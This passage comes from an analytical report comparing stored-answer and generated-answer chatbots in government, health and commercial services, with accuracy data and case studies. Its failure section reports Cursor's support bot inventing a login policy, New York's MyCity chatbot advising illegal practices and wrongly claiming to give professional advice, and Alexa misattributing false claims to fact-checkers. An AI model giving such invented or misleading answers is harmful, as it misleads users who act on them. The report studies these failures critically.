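| June–July 2025 | 1,763 | 94% |
| October–November 2025 | 2,866 | 95% |
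| December 2025–January 2026 | 3,222 | 96.7% |

These are good results for an older model, and the questions came from people using the service. But the questions concerned dozens of institutions, so the results don't show how accurate the answers about tax were. Experts evaluated 30% of the questions, and the evaluation didn't include a stored-answer system.

The Canadian Digital Service (2025) adds that expert reviewers found no harmful responses. Recording harm separately is a good idea because one dangerous answer can matter more than many small mistakes. But even if this finding covers all of the roughly 2,350 expert-evaluated questions, the true rate of harmful answers could be as high as about 1 in 800.

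### The Lighthouse evaluation

Stored answers did better than generated ones in the test of Lighthouse, a chatbot for civil rights archives. Aydin and colleagues compared five systems on questions about John Henry McCray, a South Carolina journalist and activist, and the movement around him. One system, built with SafeChat, returned stored answers. Three were versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model: one fine-tuned on McCray's papers and 2,000 general question-answer pairs, one fine-tuned only on general pairs, and Meta's standard instruction-following version. The fifth was a hybrid that could fall back on the stored answers.

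The test had 50 "objective" questions, each with one factual answer, and 10 "subjective" questions that called for judgment. On the objective questions, the stored-answer system scored highest, followed by the hybrid and then the model fine-tuned on the archive. Aydin and colleagues present the scores in charts without numbers, so the size of the lead is hard to tell.

The result is weak evidence about reliability because the developers had trained the stored-answer system on the test questions. It only had to recognise each question and return the answer stored with it. A harder test would have included reworded questions and questions with no stored answer, where mismatches are most likely.

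The scoring also favoured stored text. Aydin and colleagues used six measures of how closely an answer resembles a reference answer, and most of them compare words or characters. One, *Jaccard similarity*, divides the number of different words two texts share by the number of different words across both. Suppose the question is when McCray's political party began and the reference answer is "in 1944". The correct sentence "John McCray co-founded the Progressive Democratic Party in 1944" shares two words out of nine with the reference, so it scores 0.22. The wrong answer "in 1948" shares one word out of three, so it scores 0.33.

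Aydin and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They attribute the standard model's low scores on the objective questions to its long answers and note that style can affect such scores more than content does. On the subjective questions, where the expected answers were longer, the standard model beat both fine-tuned models, and the stored-answer system and the hybrid again scored well.

The reference answers for the subjective questions were a weak standard. One question was whether McCray needed to organise the Progressive Democratic Party. The project's short reference answer was one sentence, which described the party as essential to Black political participation. An expert gave it 3 for accuracy and 1 for comprehensiveness, and called it "far too short to be useful". A longer version received 5 and 4. The test compared every system's answers with the short versions, so a system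 could earn full marks for repeating an answer that the project's expert had found inadequate.

The same example shows a problem with stored answers on disputed subjects. One of the three history students had written that the party was "not necessary, but effective", but the combined answer begins with "Yes" and doesn't mention any disagreement. Expert approval does not settle a question on which experts differ, although the people who write a stored answer can choose to describe the disagreement.

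Two of the language models in the study had similar styles because both were trained on general question-answer pairs, but only one was also trained on McCray's papers. That one did better on the objective questions, so training on the papers probably helped. A current model given the relevant documents might do far better, but Aydin and colleagues did not test this approach, called retrieval-augmented generation. They accept that more advanced approaches may give better results.

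### Voters' ratings of ElectionBot-SC

Users of ElectionBot-SC, the South Carolina election chatbot described earlier, could switch between stored answers, Google Search and the language model Mixtral. Srivastava and colleagues tested it with 47 respondents from a university in the state between 19 September and 4 October 2024. They report ratings only for the stored answers, so the study doesn't provide a direct comparison.

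The respondents used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate the chatbot's answers to four prepared questions, all of which were on the stored list, and to one question of their own. Average accuracy ratings ranged from 3.92 to 4.34 for the prepared questions but fell to 3.19 for the respondents' own. But the respondents rated the prepared questions only 3.06 to 3.26 for relevance to their needs, just above the middle of the scale.

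Martin and colleagues saw a similar drop with their HIV chatbot in Nigeria. The cause of the South Carolina drop is uncertain. The list may have lacked a relevant entry, the software may have picked the wrong entry, or the chatbot may have declined to answer. Srivastava and colleagues don't separate these cases, and it's unclear how to rate the accuracy of a refusal.

The respondents' ratings also measure how accurate an answer seemed, which can differ from how accurate it was. If users notice mismatched answers more easily than invented facts, as the worked example assumed, the ratings could have made Mixtral look more accurate than it was. To measure actual accuracy, an expert would have had to check the answers against the election rules.

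### The same question under different names

A system can also be unreliable by giving different people different answers to the same question. In a 2023 study of personal finance questions, Lakkaraju, Jones and colleagues compared ChatGPT and Google's Bard with SafeFinance, a chatbot that used stored answers from FAQs on the Discover, Mastercard and Visa websites. According to a summary by Srivastava and colleagues, SafeFinance's responses stayed the same whatever the user's name was, while ChatGPT and Bard gave additional information that depended on the race and gender the name implied.

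A stored-answer system cannot rewrite its text for a particular user. This is an advantage for a bank or a public office, which should not give two customers different advice because of their names. Equal treatment is still not guaranteed, however. A name in the message may slightly change its embedding, so a question close to the match threshold could get an answer under one name and a refusal under another.

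Consistent answers can still be wrong, as when everyone receives the same outdated answer. The two language models in the study are now very old, so it cannot show how much a current model's answers vary with the user's name. An office could easily test this by sending the same questions under many names and comparing the replies.

A language model can give different answers to the same question. Aydin and colleagues cite evidence that this sometimes happens even under settings that should make the output identical each time. An office that checks a generated answer therefore cannot be sure that users will later receive the same one.

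### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares a well-built stored-answer system with a well-built generator on questions that are new to both. To do so, researchers would freeze the list of stored answers and then collect questions from real users. They should keep the questions the list doesn't cover, in the proportion users ask them. Otherwise the experiment would miss the stored-answer system's main weakness, as the Lighthouse test did.

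Both systems should have the same official material. The generator would be a current language model that retrieves the office's own pages. A third system could use the same model only to choose an entry from the stored list. If this third system beat the ordinary stored-answer system, the gain would come from better matching. Any remaining difference between the third system and the generator would show the effect of having the model write the answer.

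The office could keep its existing service and run the other systems in the background on incoming questions, so that only the graders would see the experimental answers, including any harmful ones. The generator should also answer some questions several times, because it may answer a question well once and badly the next time. A later trial could give different users different systems and track what they do. Srivastava and colleagues plan to add support for randomised trials of this kind to SafeChat.

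Experts would grade the answers without knowing which system produced them. Hiding the source is hard because stored answers have an official tone and ignore the user's circumstances, while generated answers often mention them. Graders will still recognise some answers even if researchers give them all the same layout, so the researchers should ask graders to guess the source of each answer and publish how often the guesses are right. Two experts should grade each answer separately against the rules in force on the day of the question.

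Graders need to distinguish complete correct answers, correct answers that omit something the user needs, wrong answers and refusals. For each refusal, they would record whether the official material contained the answer. For each wrong or incomplete answer, they would judge what could happen to someone who acted on it. A library and an election office could then apply their own values of w and n to the same results and reach different decisions.

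The number of questions needed depends on what the researchers want to detect. The first three rows below show how many questions give about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, assuming the two systems' errors are independent. The last row shows how many are needed to be 95% confident that the rate of harmful answers is low after seeing none.

| Aim | Questions needed |
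|---|---|
| Tell 33% accuracy from 83% | about 20 |
| Tell a 5% error rate from 10% | about 430 |
| Tell a 4% error rate from 6% | about 1,900 |
| Show that fewer than 1 answer in 1,000 is harmful | about 3,000 |

About 20 questions would probably have been enough to confirm a gap as wide as the one between Charlie and the public AI tools. Detecting the smaller differences that now seem likely on ordinary questions would take far more, though fewer than the table gives if both systems tend to fail on the same questions. A government can grade that many answers. Experts evaluated about 2,350 of the questions in the trials that Canada.ca describes, and those questions could also have been put to a stored-answer system.

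## Records from public services in daily use

Public services that answer questions every day have far larger records than the studies described so far. But the organisations that build and run these services took most of the measurements themselves, and they don't all define a correct answer the same way.

### Approved health content in South Africa

South Africa's National Department of Health launched MomConnect, a free messaging service for pregnant women and new mothers, in 2014. Users receive health advice by SMS or WhatsApp and can send in questions. The service has supported more than 5.2 million mothers, according to *MomConnect*, a profile by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

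Verma (2022), in *Using AI to improve maternal health chatbots in South Africa*, describes a helpdesk where people used to handle all the questions. Operators searched a collection of standard answers and forwarded the one that fitted. If none did, a trained midwife replied. At peak times three operators received more than 1,200 messages a day, and women could wait hours for an answer.

The research organisation IDinsight built Ask-A-Question to take over the operators' search. The software matches each message to stored answers that health professionals have vetted and the government has approved.

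IDinsight considered generated answers for Ask-A-Question and decided against them. In *Why "Ask A Question"?*, Ravinutala (2024) argues that no system at the time was at once cheap, able to serve huge numbers of people and guaranteed free of errors. A hallucination about a pregnancy could be deadly, and would embarrass the government and damage trust in the service. Organisations that use Ask-A-Question therefore turn their documents into short "content cards", and the software returns the five most relevant cards word for word. Organisations willing to accept some hallucinations can switch on language-model summaries.

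Ravinutala also promises complete accuracy and "no misleading responses", which goes too far, since a mismatched card can still mislead.

The service's own figures show that mismatches were common. When IDinsight tested an early version on past helpdesk chats in 2022, the right stored answer was among the first five suggestions about 65% of the time. Praekelt.org, which ran the helpline with the government, had set a minimum of 50%. Verma doesn't say who decided which answer was right for each chat.

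*The Power of Dialogue* gives later figures from Reach Digital Health, the South African organisation that now works on MomConnect with the health department. It reports 83% accuracy in matching and 85% in detecting urgent messages. It doesn't say who graded the results, or whether the 83% refers to the first suggestion or the first five. If it refers to the first five, the share of messages with no right suggestion has fallen from 35% to 17%, and if it refers to the first alone, the improvement is larger.

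Reach says that Ask-A-Question had handled over 880,000 questions by 2025. Its conference abstract, *AI-Powered Personalisation at Scale* (2026), gives over 600,000 by May 2025. The figures may cover different periods or count messages differently. If 17% of the questions had no right match, that would be about 100,000 to 150,000 questions, so what the service does after a mismatch matters a lot.

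### Several suggestions and a human helpdesk

Offering five answers limits the harm because the woman makes the final choice and can skip a wrong first suggestion for a correct third one. A list also makes it obvious that the answers are only possible matches, whereas a single reply looks definitive. If none fits, she can forward her question to the helpdesk, so a mismatch she notices does no more harm than a refusal.

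This works only if she can tell which answer applies to her. Someone with a severe headache late in pregnancy may not know it can be a danger sign and may choose a card about ordinary headaches.

MomConnect has a separate urgency check for such cases. In the version Verma describes, the software looked for words that suggest a medical emergency. It was meant to move a message containing such words up the operators' queue and send the woman a fixed reply about contacting her nearest medical provider.

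*Enhancing Maternal Healthcare* describes a newer method that Zhao and Samey were developing with MomConnect and Google's charitable arm. A small language model compares the message with a list of danger signs, such as "Baby moves less" and "Changes to vision". It returns the closest sign, a probability that the message is urgent, and a reason. The model only sorts messages, so a false statement in its reasoning never reaches the mother as medical advice. It can still endanger her by labeling an urgent message as ordinary.

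An accuracy of 85% is a poor guide to how often a system misses urgent messages. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are urgent. A system that catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 145 others is 85% accurate, but so is one that catches only 50 and wrongly flags 100. Software that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate. Zhao and Samey recognise that this is a problem because most real messages are not urgent, and they also measure how well their model ranks urgent messages above the rest. Reach publishes only the 85% figure, not the share of urgent messages that the system missed.

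By May 2025, about 100,000 urgent queries to MomConnect had needed a person, between 11% and 17% of all questions, depending on which total is right. Passing these queries on helps only if somebody replies quickly. PROMPTS, a similar service in Kenya, sends automated guidance in about 86% of cases and passes the rest to clinical staff. According to *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*, these staff work around the clock and respond to high-priority messages within a minute. Reach gives no response time for MomConnect.

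The effect on the helpdesk's workload is also unclear. IDinsight's *Behind Ask A Question* reports a 60% reduction but doesn't explain how it was measured. Bizcommunity's *MomConnect celebrates 10 years of transforming maternal and child health in SA* reports that Ask-A-Question was receiving about 38,000 messages a month and the helpdesk about 40,000. That is roughly 1,300 helpdesk messages a day, slightly more than the peak load that Verma describes. The helpdesk clearly remained busy, although demand may have grown so much that it would otherwise have received far more messages, and one conversation can contain several messages.

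A lighter workload wouldn't prove that the answers were good, either, because a woman who gives up after receiving five irrelevant cards saves the operators as much work as one who finds what she needs.

The programme's health results also don't show whether matched answers are safer than generated ones. The 2026 abstract compares 96% antenatal attendance among MomConnect's users with a national average of 76%. But women usually join at their first antenatal visit, so most users in the comparison had already attended once. The comparison also covers the whole programme, including its reminders.

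### Generated answers from official British guidance

GOV.UK Chat uses retrieval-augmented generation. The Government Digital Service, which runs the British government's website, built it to answer questions using about 80,000 pages of official guidance. The current version uses Anthropic's Claude models.

Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a system in which a language model acts as a router, classifying each message as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that official guidance can answer, and selecting a response strategy from a fixed set. The system can ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question. It then searches GOV.UK for relevant sections, giving extra weight to current documents, and the model writes an answer with links to the sections it used.

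The system has two *guardrails*, or automatic safety checks. One blocks inappropriate questions before the model writes an answer, and the other checks the answer before the user sees it. During two public pilots, the guardrails stopped all 508 attempts to trick the system into an inappropriate or harmful response. This result is reassuring about deliberate misuse, but it doesn't show how well the guardrails catch ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong tax threshold.

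If GOV.UK doesn't contain a complete answer, the system can give a partial one and point to the closest guidance. For the voter who moved, a partial answer might confirm the need to register again and link to a page about deadlines. This is more useful than a refusal, provided the voter realises the answer is incomplete.

In the first pilot of GOV.UK Chat, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web, and in the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the GOV.UK app. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest. Subject experts and automated tools graded an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards for content published on GOV.UK, so a correct but incomplete answer could count as inaccurate.

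The system answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy applies to those answers, about 79 of every 100 such questions received an accurate answer, 9 received an inaccurate one and 12 received none. The Government Digital Service says that inaccurate answers often cover some aspects of a question but not others. It doesn't say how many of these answers contain a false statement, although its developers assess factual accuracy and completeness separately. Publishing both scores would help anyone comparing the system with stored answers, because leaving out a link and inventing a deadline can do very different amounts of harm.

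GOV.UK Chat became available in the app on 26 March 2026 without publicity and officially launched on 14 May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and performance was the same as in the recent pilot, according to Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Neither that announcement nor Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) gives a new accuracy score, and the latter still called the tool experimental in August.

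An outside test was less favourable. In May, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for the public, asked the chatbot a series of common tax questions. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that the chatbot's accuracy seemed lower than 90%, though the group tested far fewer questions than the government and doesn't give its own percentage.

Some of the answers were good. When asked whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest had to file a tax return, the chatbot gave the correct £10,000 threshold and said that other circumstances could still require one. But it also told a user that giving a house to a sister would not trigger capital gains tax. In fact, tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax.

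The group also asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to pay back the winter fuel payment, a heating benefit. The chatbot began its answer with "No". The £35,000 threshold applies to total taxable income, so someone with other income might have to repay the money. The chatbot then suggested checking the threshold and linked to the right page, but a person in a hurry could easily stop after the first line.

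A stored answer to the same question would probably state the rule that people with a total taxable income above £35,000 have to repay. It would be less personal, since the user would have to add up their own income, but it would not open with a conclusion that depends on facts the user never gave. The chatbot's answer was risky because the chatbot tried to tailor it to the user.

### Canada's trials

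Canada's government-wide AI Answers service searches federal websites when a question arrives and downloads the pages it needs. Its designers keep answers to about four sentences with a single link, and limit conversations to three questions. The Canada.ca Experience Office's *Canada.ca AI Answers wasn't built in a day* (2026) explains that longer conversations had made the model rely more on its training and less on official pages.

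The table shows the number of graded answers alongside the accuracy figures given earlier. The margins of error are calculated from the sample sizes, on the assumption that the graders chose answers at random.

| Trial | Questions asked | Answers graded | Accuracy | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–July 2025 | 1,763 | 800, or about 230 | 94% | 1.6 or 3.1 points |
| October–November 2025 | 2,866 | 994 | 95% | 1.4 points |
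| December 2025–January 2026 | 3,222 | 1,155 | 96.7% | 1.0 point |

The Canada.ca Experience Office gives conflicting sample sizes for the first trial. It first says that experts evaluated 800 questions, and later that they evaluated 13%, which is about 230. The smaller number fits its statement that experts evaluated 30% of the questions across all three trials. If that number is right, the rise from 94% to 95% is well within the margin of error. The third trial also drew people from different web pages, including ones about employment insurance and measles, so different questions may explain some of the later rise.

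Experts from the government departments did most of the grading, though software scored 174 answers in the last sample. Graders counted an answer as accurate if they found no error in it. The office also counted "golden" answers, those that were fully correct and useful. The share of golden answers rose from 66% in the first trial to 80.5% in the second, where about one answer in seven was accurate but not golden. In the third trial, the most common complaint was that the link led to a general topic page rather than the page the user needed.

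FWD50's July 2026 conference talk *Build experts into AI. Don't bolt audits on* mentions a fourth trial and experts from 15 departments, but repeats the 96.7% figure. The Government of Canada expects to launch the service in the 2026–27 financial year.

The developers also tested ChatGPT on questions people often ask at Canada.ca. In Canada School of Public Service's *The AI Answers Solution, by Employment and Social Development Canada* (2026), product manager Gil Côté puts ChatGPT's accuracy at about 56%. He doesn't say which model they used, whether it could search the web or how AI Answers scored on the same questions. The result may well reflect an advantage for a system restricted to official pages, but it is too vague to show how large.

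### Outdated pages and upkeep

The Canadian trials revealed problems in the official pages. Employment and Social Development Canada found that its instructions for submitting forms were out of date and that it lacked adequate information for employees about records of employment. The Treasury Board Secretariat found gaps, as well as instructions that weren't in plain language. One participant said that unclear pages led to confusing answers.

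An answer that faithfully follows an outdated page is still false, and the model may choose the wrong reading of an ambiguous page. The Canada.ca Experience Office doesn't report how many of its errors had each cause.

Neither a better language model nor a stored answer would fix an outdated page. An editor who wrote an FAQ entry from the old instructions for submitting forms would have copied the mistake, and every user who asked how to submit a form would have received it.

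After somebody corrects a page, AI Answers can use the new text for the next question because it downloads the page each time. A system that searches a saved copy has to update the copy first. A stored FAQ stays wrong until somebody finds and revises every entry that the change affects. If the imaginary state moves its deadline from 30 to 45 days, the editor may have to change the entries on moving house, turning 18 and registering by post. If the editor misses one, the service will tell some voters 45 days and others 30, and both answers will be in approved wording.

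Longer lists of stored answers take more work to review. If checking an entry takes ten minutes, an editor can review the 41 answers in South Carolina's election chatbot in about seven hours. Reviewing one entry for each of GOV.UK's 80,000 pages of guidance would take over 13,000 hours. Michael Karlin of the Canadian Digital Service rejected even a prepared search index for Canada's government websites, which have more than ten million pages. He told Riehl, in *Inside Ottawa’s cautious experiment with an AI-powered digital help desk*, that the index would require people "to constantly curate the data".

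A chatbot that downloads the latest page still needs people to oversee it. When the Canadian government announced its 2025 budget, the AI Answers team added special instructions within an hour, then tested questions and adjusted the links once the budget pages were online. Also, if someone publishes a wrong figure on a live page, the chatbot may repeat it within minutes, whereas an FAQ editor who has to approve each change has a chance to catch it.

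Stored answers are easier to fix than generated ones when the wording is at fault. Users of Ask-A-Question can report that a card is confusing or outdated, and once an editor corrects it, everyone who later receives that card gets the new text. The Government Digital Service says that GOV.UK Chat covers too many pages for fixes aimed at specific questions, so each improvement has to work across the whole system. Its developers can correct a faulty source page, but if the page was right and the generated answer misstated it, they have to change the search, the instructions or the model, and then check that they haven't made other answers worse.

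An accurate official page may not help people who ask a general search engine. *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Broome, 2026) relays an example from two officials at Britain's Department for Business and Trade. Someone who searched for the cost of setting up a charity saw an AI summary that gave £40 by post or £13 online. The fees for incorporating a company had been £124 and £100 since 1 February 2026. The official guidance gave these correct fees, but the department had no control over the summary. Broome doesn't say where the wrong figures came from.

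### Why these percentages cannot be ranked

Anyone who lists the published scores in order will put the generated answers on top.

| Service | Score | What counted as correct | Who graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MomConnect, 2022 | 65% | The right stored answer was among the first five | Not stated |
| MomConnect, later figure | 83% | A correct FAQ match, not defined further | Not stated |
| GOV.UK Chat | 90% | The answer met all standards for published content | Experts and automated tools |
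| AI Answers, third trial | 96.7% | The answer contained no error | Mostly departmental experts |

Which service scores higher depends heavily on how the scores are defined. In its second trial, AI Answers scored 95% when graders looked for errors, but only 80.5% when an answer also had to be fully useful. GOV.UK Chat's 90% falls between the two, but neither comparison shows which service is better, because the British standard isn't identical to either Canadian one.

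MomConnect's scores measure whether the software found the right text, not whether the text is true, which health professionals checked beforehand. When the software fails, a woman sees unsuitable suggestions, but she may recognise them as unsuitable and ask the helpdesk. GOV.UK Chat may instead give a confident but wrong answer about capital gains tax. Counting each failure as one error hides the difference in how likely people are to act on it.

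Evaluators also differ in what they count as true. GOV.UK Chat's developers check facts against GOV.UK, so an answer that repeats an outdated page could pass. Canadian experts who knew the current rules could notice when a page was wrong, and some did.

The scores also differ in how they account for unanswered questions. GOV.UK Chat's 90% has to be read alongside the 12% of suitable questions it left unanswered. AI Answers sometimes replies that a subject is a provincial responsibility, or that no federal page has the answer. The Canada.ca Experience Office doesn't say how it counts these replies. If graders count them as accurate, a trial with many unsuitable questions will score higher than one with few.

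Finally, the services receive different questions, so a system could score 96% on one set and do badly on the other. Many Canadians ask how to sign in to an account, and in the second trial at least one question in ten was about AI Answers itself. MomConnect receives misspelled, incomplete messages such as "pain in my belly", which may describe indigestion or an emergency.

The British and Canadian teams could find out how much their standards matter by exchanging a few hundred answers and grading each other's. Each team would need help from an expert on the other country's rules, but they would not need a new trial. With even less work, MomConnect's operators could estimate how many urgent messages the software misses by having midwives read a random sample of the messages it marked as not urgent.

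## Documented failures of both kinds

Reports of individual failures include details that an accuracy score leaves out, such as what the user read, who noticed the mistake and how the operator responded.

### A stored answer to the wrong question

In October 2021, someone told a chatbot on the website of Singapore's Ministry of Health that their daughter had tested positive for COVID-19, and asked what to do. The chatbot advised using condoms or abstaining from sex for at least the whole of a female partner's pregnancy. When another user asked where to get a rapid test, it listed the kinds of clinic that offer the polio vaccine. Malay Mail reports that screenshots of these answers spread online, mostly to confusion and amusement. On 4 October the ministry switched the chatbot off and referred people to the government's COVID-19 website.

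The chatbot, Ask Jamie, ran on 70 government websites, and each agency had its own version for its own subjects. The ministry called the replies "misaligned" and promised a system check, but gave no cause. They look like stored answers matched to the wrong questions. The condom advice resembles standard guidance on Zika, a virus that can harm an unborn child, and the polio answer has the right form for a question that begins with "where". Both replies were probably true and useful to their intended readers. Either the ministry had no suitable COVID-19 entries or the software ranked them too low, and no match threshold kept out the wrong ones.

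Hardly anyone looking for a test kit would act on an answer about polio, so the main harm was probably that worried parents got no help. But the fault was awkward to fix. Rewriting the answers would not have helped, because nothing was wrong with them. The ministry eventually withdrew every answer on its site while it worked on the matching. The other agencies kept their versions running.

### Genuine text that lost its context

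Search engines and voice assistants also return text that people wrote, but usually nobody has approved it as an answer to the user's question. Google's *featured snippets*, for example, are passages that software extracts from a web page and shows above the search results with a link to the page.

In October 2021, a Twitter user reported that the snippet for "had a seizure now what" listed things to avoid as if they were things to do. First-aid pages commonly warn people not to hold down someone having a seizure or put anything in their mouth. Without the words "do not", these warnings become dangerous instructions. The technology site The Verge confirmed the result at the time, and it had disappeared by late December, according to PhoneArena's *10-year old girl might have died had she followed Alexa's recommendation*.

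Removing that snippet did not solve the general problem. In August 2022, Google announced that it was showing 40% fewer snippets for questions with a false premise, such as "when did snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln". But Pandu Nayak, a senior Google search executive, acknowledged that the new systems would not help with errors like the one about seizures. His comment appears in techyes' *Google search featured snippets update false premises consensus results*, a copy of an article from The Verge. The seizure question had no false premise, and the error arose because the software left out part of an apparently sound web page.

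Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, had made a similar mistake in December 2021. When a 10-year-old girl asked it for a challenge, it told her to plug a phone charger halfway into a wall outlet and touch a penny to the exposed prongs. TechRadar's *Alexa told a child to try a dangerous stunt* reports that Alexa had found the text through Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The Independent's *Why Amazon Alexa told a 10-year-old to do a deadly challenge* reports that the text came from an article that called the challenge "stupid" and "disturbing" and warned readers not to attempt it. A check that looked only for Alexa's sentence in the article would have found it. Amazon quickly removed the answer, and TechRadar got nothing dangerous when it asked for a challenge a few days later.

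In October 2024, a reader told the fact-checking charity Full Fact about another case. When asked whether the recent Northern Lights were natural, Alexa had replied that a research facility in Alaska had generated them, and had cited Full Fact's website as the source. Full Fact had published an article debunking that claim. When Full Fact tried other questions, Alexa also attributed to it the false statements that members of parliament could claim £50 for a breakfast and that Britain's prime minister was boycotting diplomatic relations with Israel.

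Full Fact puts two boxes at the top of almost every article, one for the claim and one for its verdict, tagged so that software can distinguish them. It thinks Alexa read out the claim and ignored the verdict. Amazon never explained the details, but later said its systems had pulled the responses out of context. In at least one case, Alexa correctly quoted Full Fact's verdict, which was that Nurofen tablets contain no graphene oxide.

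Naming the source made these errors worse. The attribution was accurate only in that the words appeared on Full Fact's site, but it gave listeners who trust fact-checkers more reason to believe the claim about Alaska.

The wrong answers stopped within about a day after Amazon was asked about them. Later that month, Full Fact tried new questions, and Alexa repeated debunked claims and attributed them to two other fact-checkers, the Australian Associated Press and VERA Files in the Philippines. One claim was that the US drug regulator had found no evidence that the mpox virus exists. Full Fact's *Amazon’s Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* (2024) reports that those answers were also gone the next day. Each time, Amazon seems to have fixed individual answers without much changing how Alexa chose its sentences.

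An ordinary FAQ entry has some protection against this kind of error because an editor has approved the whole text as the answer to a particular question. It loses that protection if a developer fills the FAQ using software that cuts official pages into pieces, or if a voice assistant reads out only the first lines. Editors can help by writing each warning as a full sentence, such as "Don't put anything in the person's mouth", which still makes sense without the heading above it.

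A *Guardian* investigation found that a Google AI summary gave people with pancreatic cancer the opposite of the recommended dietary advice, as Futurism reports in *Dangerous Advice*.

### False legal advice in New York

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners with the city's rules. It used Microsoft's AI service and was supposed to draw on more than 2,000 of the city's web pages. In March 2024, the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY reported that it was telling businesses they could break the law.

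When asked whether landlords have to accept tenants on rental assistance, New York City's chatbot answered that they do not. The city has banned such discrimination since 2008, with some exceptions, and Quartz found the rule on the city's website. The chatbot also told businesses that they could take a cut of workers' tips and refuse cash, both of which are illegal. *New York City’s AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* (Offenhartz, 2024), an Associated Press report, also describes advice that misstated local policy and notes that the city chose to leave the chatbot online.

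The chatbot's answers were also inconsistent. A tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if the landlord fails to make repairs, and got a flat "no". When reporters sent the same words twice, they got two very different answers, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*. The city may have been changing the system at the time, so the variation may not all be due to chance. Officials had added a notice telling visitors not to treat the chatbot's responses as professional advice, but when The Markup asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it said yes.

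The city has not explained why the chatbot got the law wrong. Its search may have missed the right pages, or the model may have received them but answered from its training instead. By September 2024 the city had replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 to improve accuracy, its chief technology officer said at a hearing transcribed in citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024). Changing the model would do little to fix answers that were wrong because the search missed a page.

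The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* (2025) found that the chatbot still gave inconsistent answers. When auditors asked how a business should dispose of its trash, it replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they asked again. It also failed on "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but succeeded when they moved the word "kid" to the end. A stored-answer system could easily make the second mistake, because rewording a question changes its similarity scores. It would not normally make the first, because the same words produce the same scores unless someone has changed the system.

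The audit also disputes the city technology office's claim that the chatbot was over 95% accurate, with almost no hallucinations. It found that the office had divided by the number of prompts "recorded" rather than the number of questions asked. Dividing by questions asked gave an accuracy between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. These figures don't measure how many users read something false, because unanswered questions probably lower the accuracy too.

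The auditors and the office also disagreed about user ratings. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 and rated only 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors stress that 71% of the ratings were negative, while the office stresses that about 2% of all responses drew a complaint. Neither percentage measures accuracy, because a user who reads a convincing false answer has no reason to complain, and a satisfied user seldom leaves a rating.

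Cost mattered as much as accuracy in the end of New York City's chatbot. In early 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible savings, putting its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February (The Markup, *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*, 2026), almost two years after the first reports of illegal advice.

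### An invented policy at Cursor

In April 2025, Cursor, a tool for writing code, began logging some customers out when they switched between devices. Customers who emailed support got a reply from "Sam", a chatbot, which said this was expected under a new login policy. No such policy existed. eWeek quotes the email as presenting "one device per subscription" as a core security feature.

*A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the story spread quickly among programmers, some of whom said they were cancelling their subscriptions. According to CX Today's *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*, a correction appeared on Reddit about three hours after the complaints. The company confirmed that customers could use several machines. It had recently changed how it secured login sessions and was investigating whether that had caused the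 logouts.

The company did not publish how the chatbot worked. The model probably had no document explaining the fault, because nobody had yet diagnosed it, and produced an explanation that fitted the symptoms. The policy was false, and presumably no source supported it either, which makes it a hallucination in both senses of the word. A stored-answer system would have had no entry for such a new problem. It might have declined to answer or returned general login instructions, which would have annoyed customers without giving them a reason to cancel.

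Customers had little chance of catching this error, because many software companies do limit subscriptions to one device and only Cursor's staff knew for certain that Cursor did not. People protested because they disliked the policy, so an invented rule that pleased them, such as a generous refund period, might have gone unchallenged for much longer.

Cursor responded by labelling its AI support replies, and it continued to use them. By that December, according to its chief executive, an AI help desk was handling 80% of support tickets from the company's own employees (Nolan, 2025, *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*).

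### The Air Canada case

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back at the ordinary price and applied within the week. Air Canada refused the application because it did not allow bereavement claims after travel.

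The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's reply linked to the correct policy, which ruled out claims after the journey. When Moffatt sent a screenshot, an Air Canada employee admitted that the reply used "misleading words", pointed to the link, and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Rivers (2024) treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Such a claim requires that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

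Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, he reasoned, and the airline is responsible for everything on its website, whether a static page or a chatbot supplies it. He also rejected the argument about the link. Air Canada had not explained why its "Bereavement travel" page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. (The damages seem to be $10 too low. The two fares in the decision add up to $1,640.36, but Rivers used $1,630.36.)

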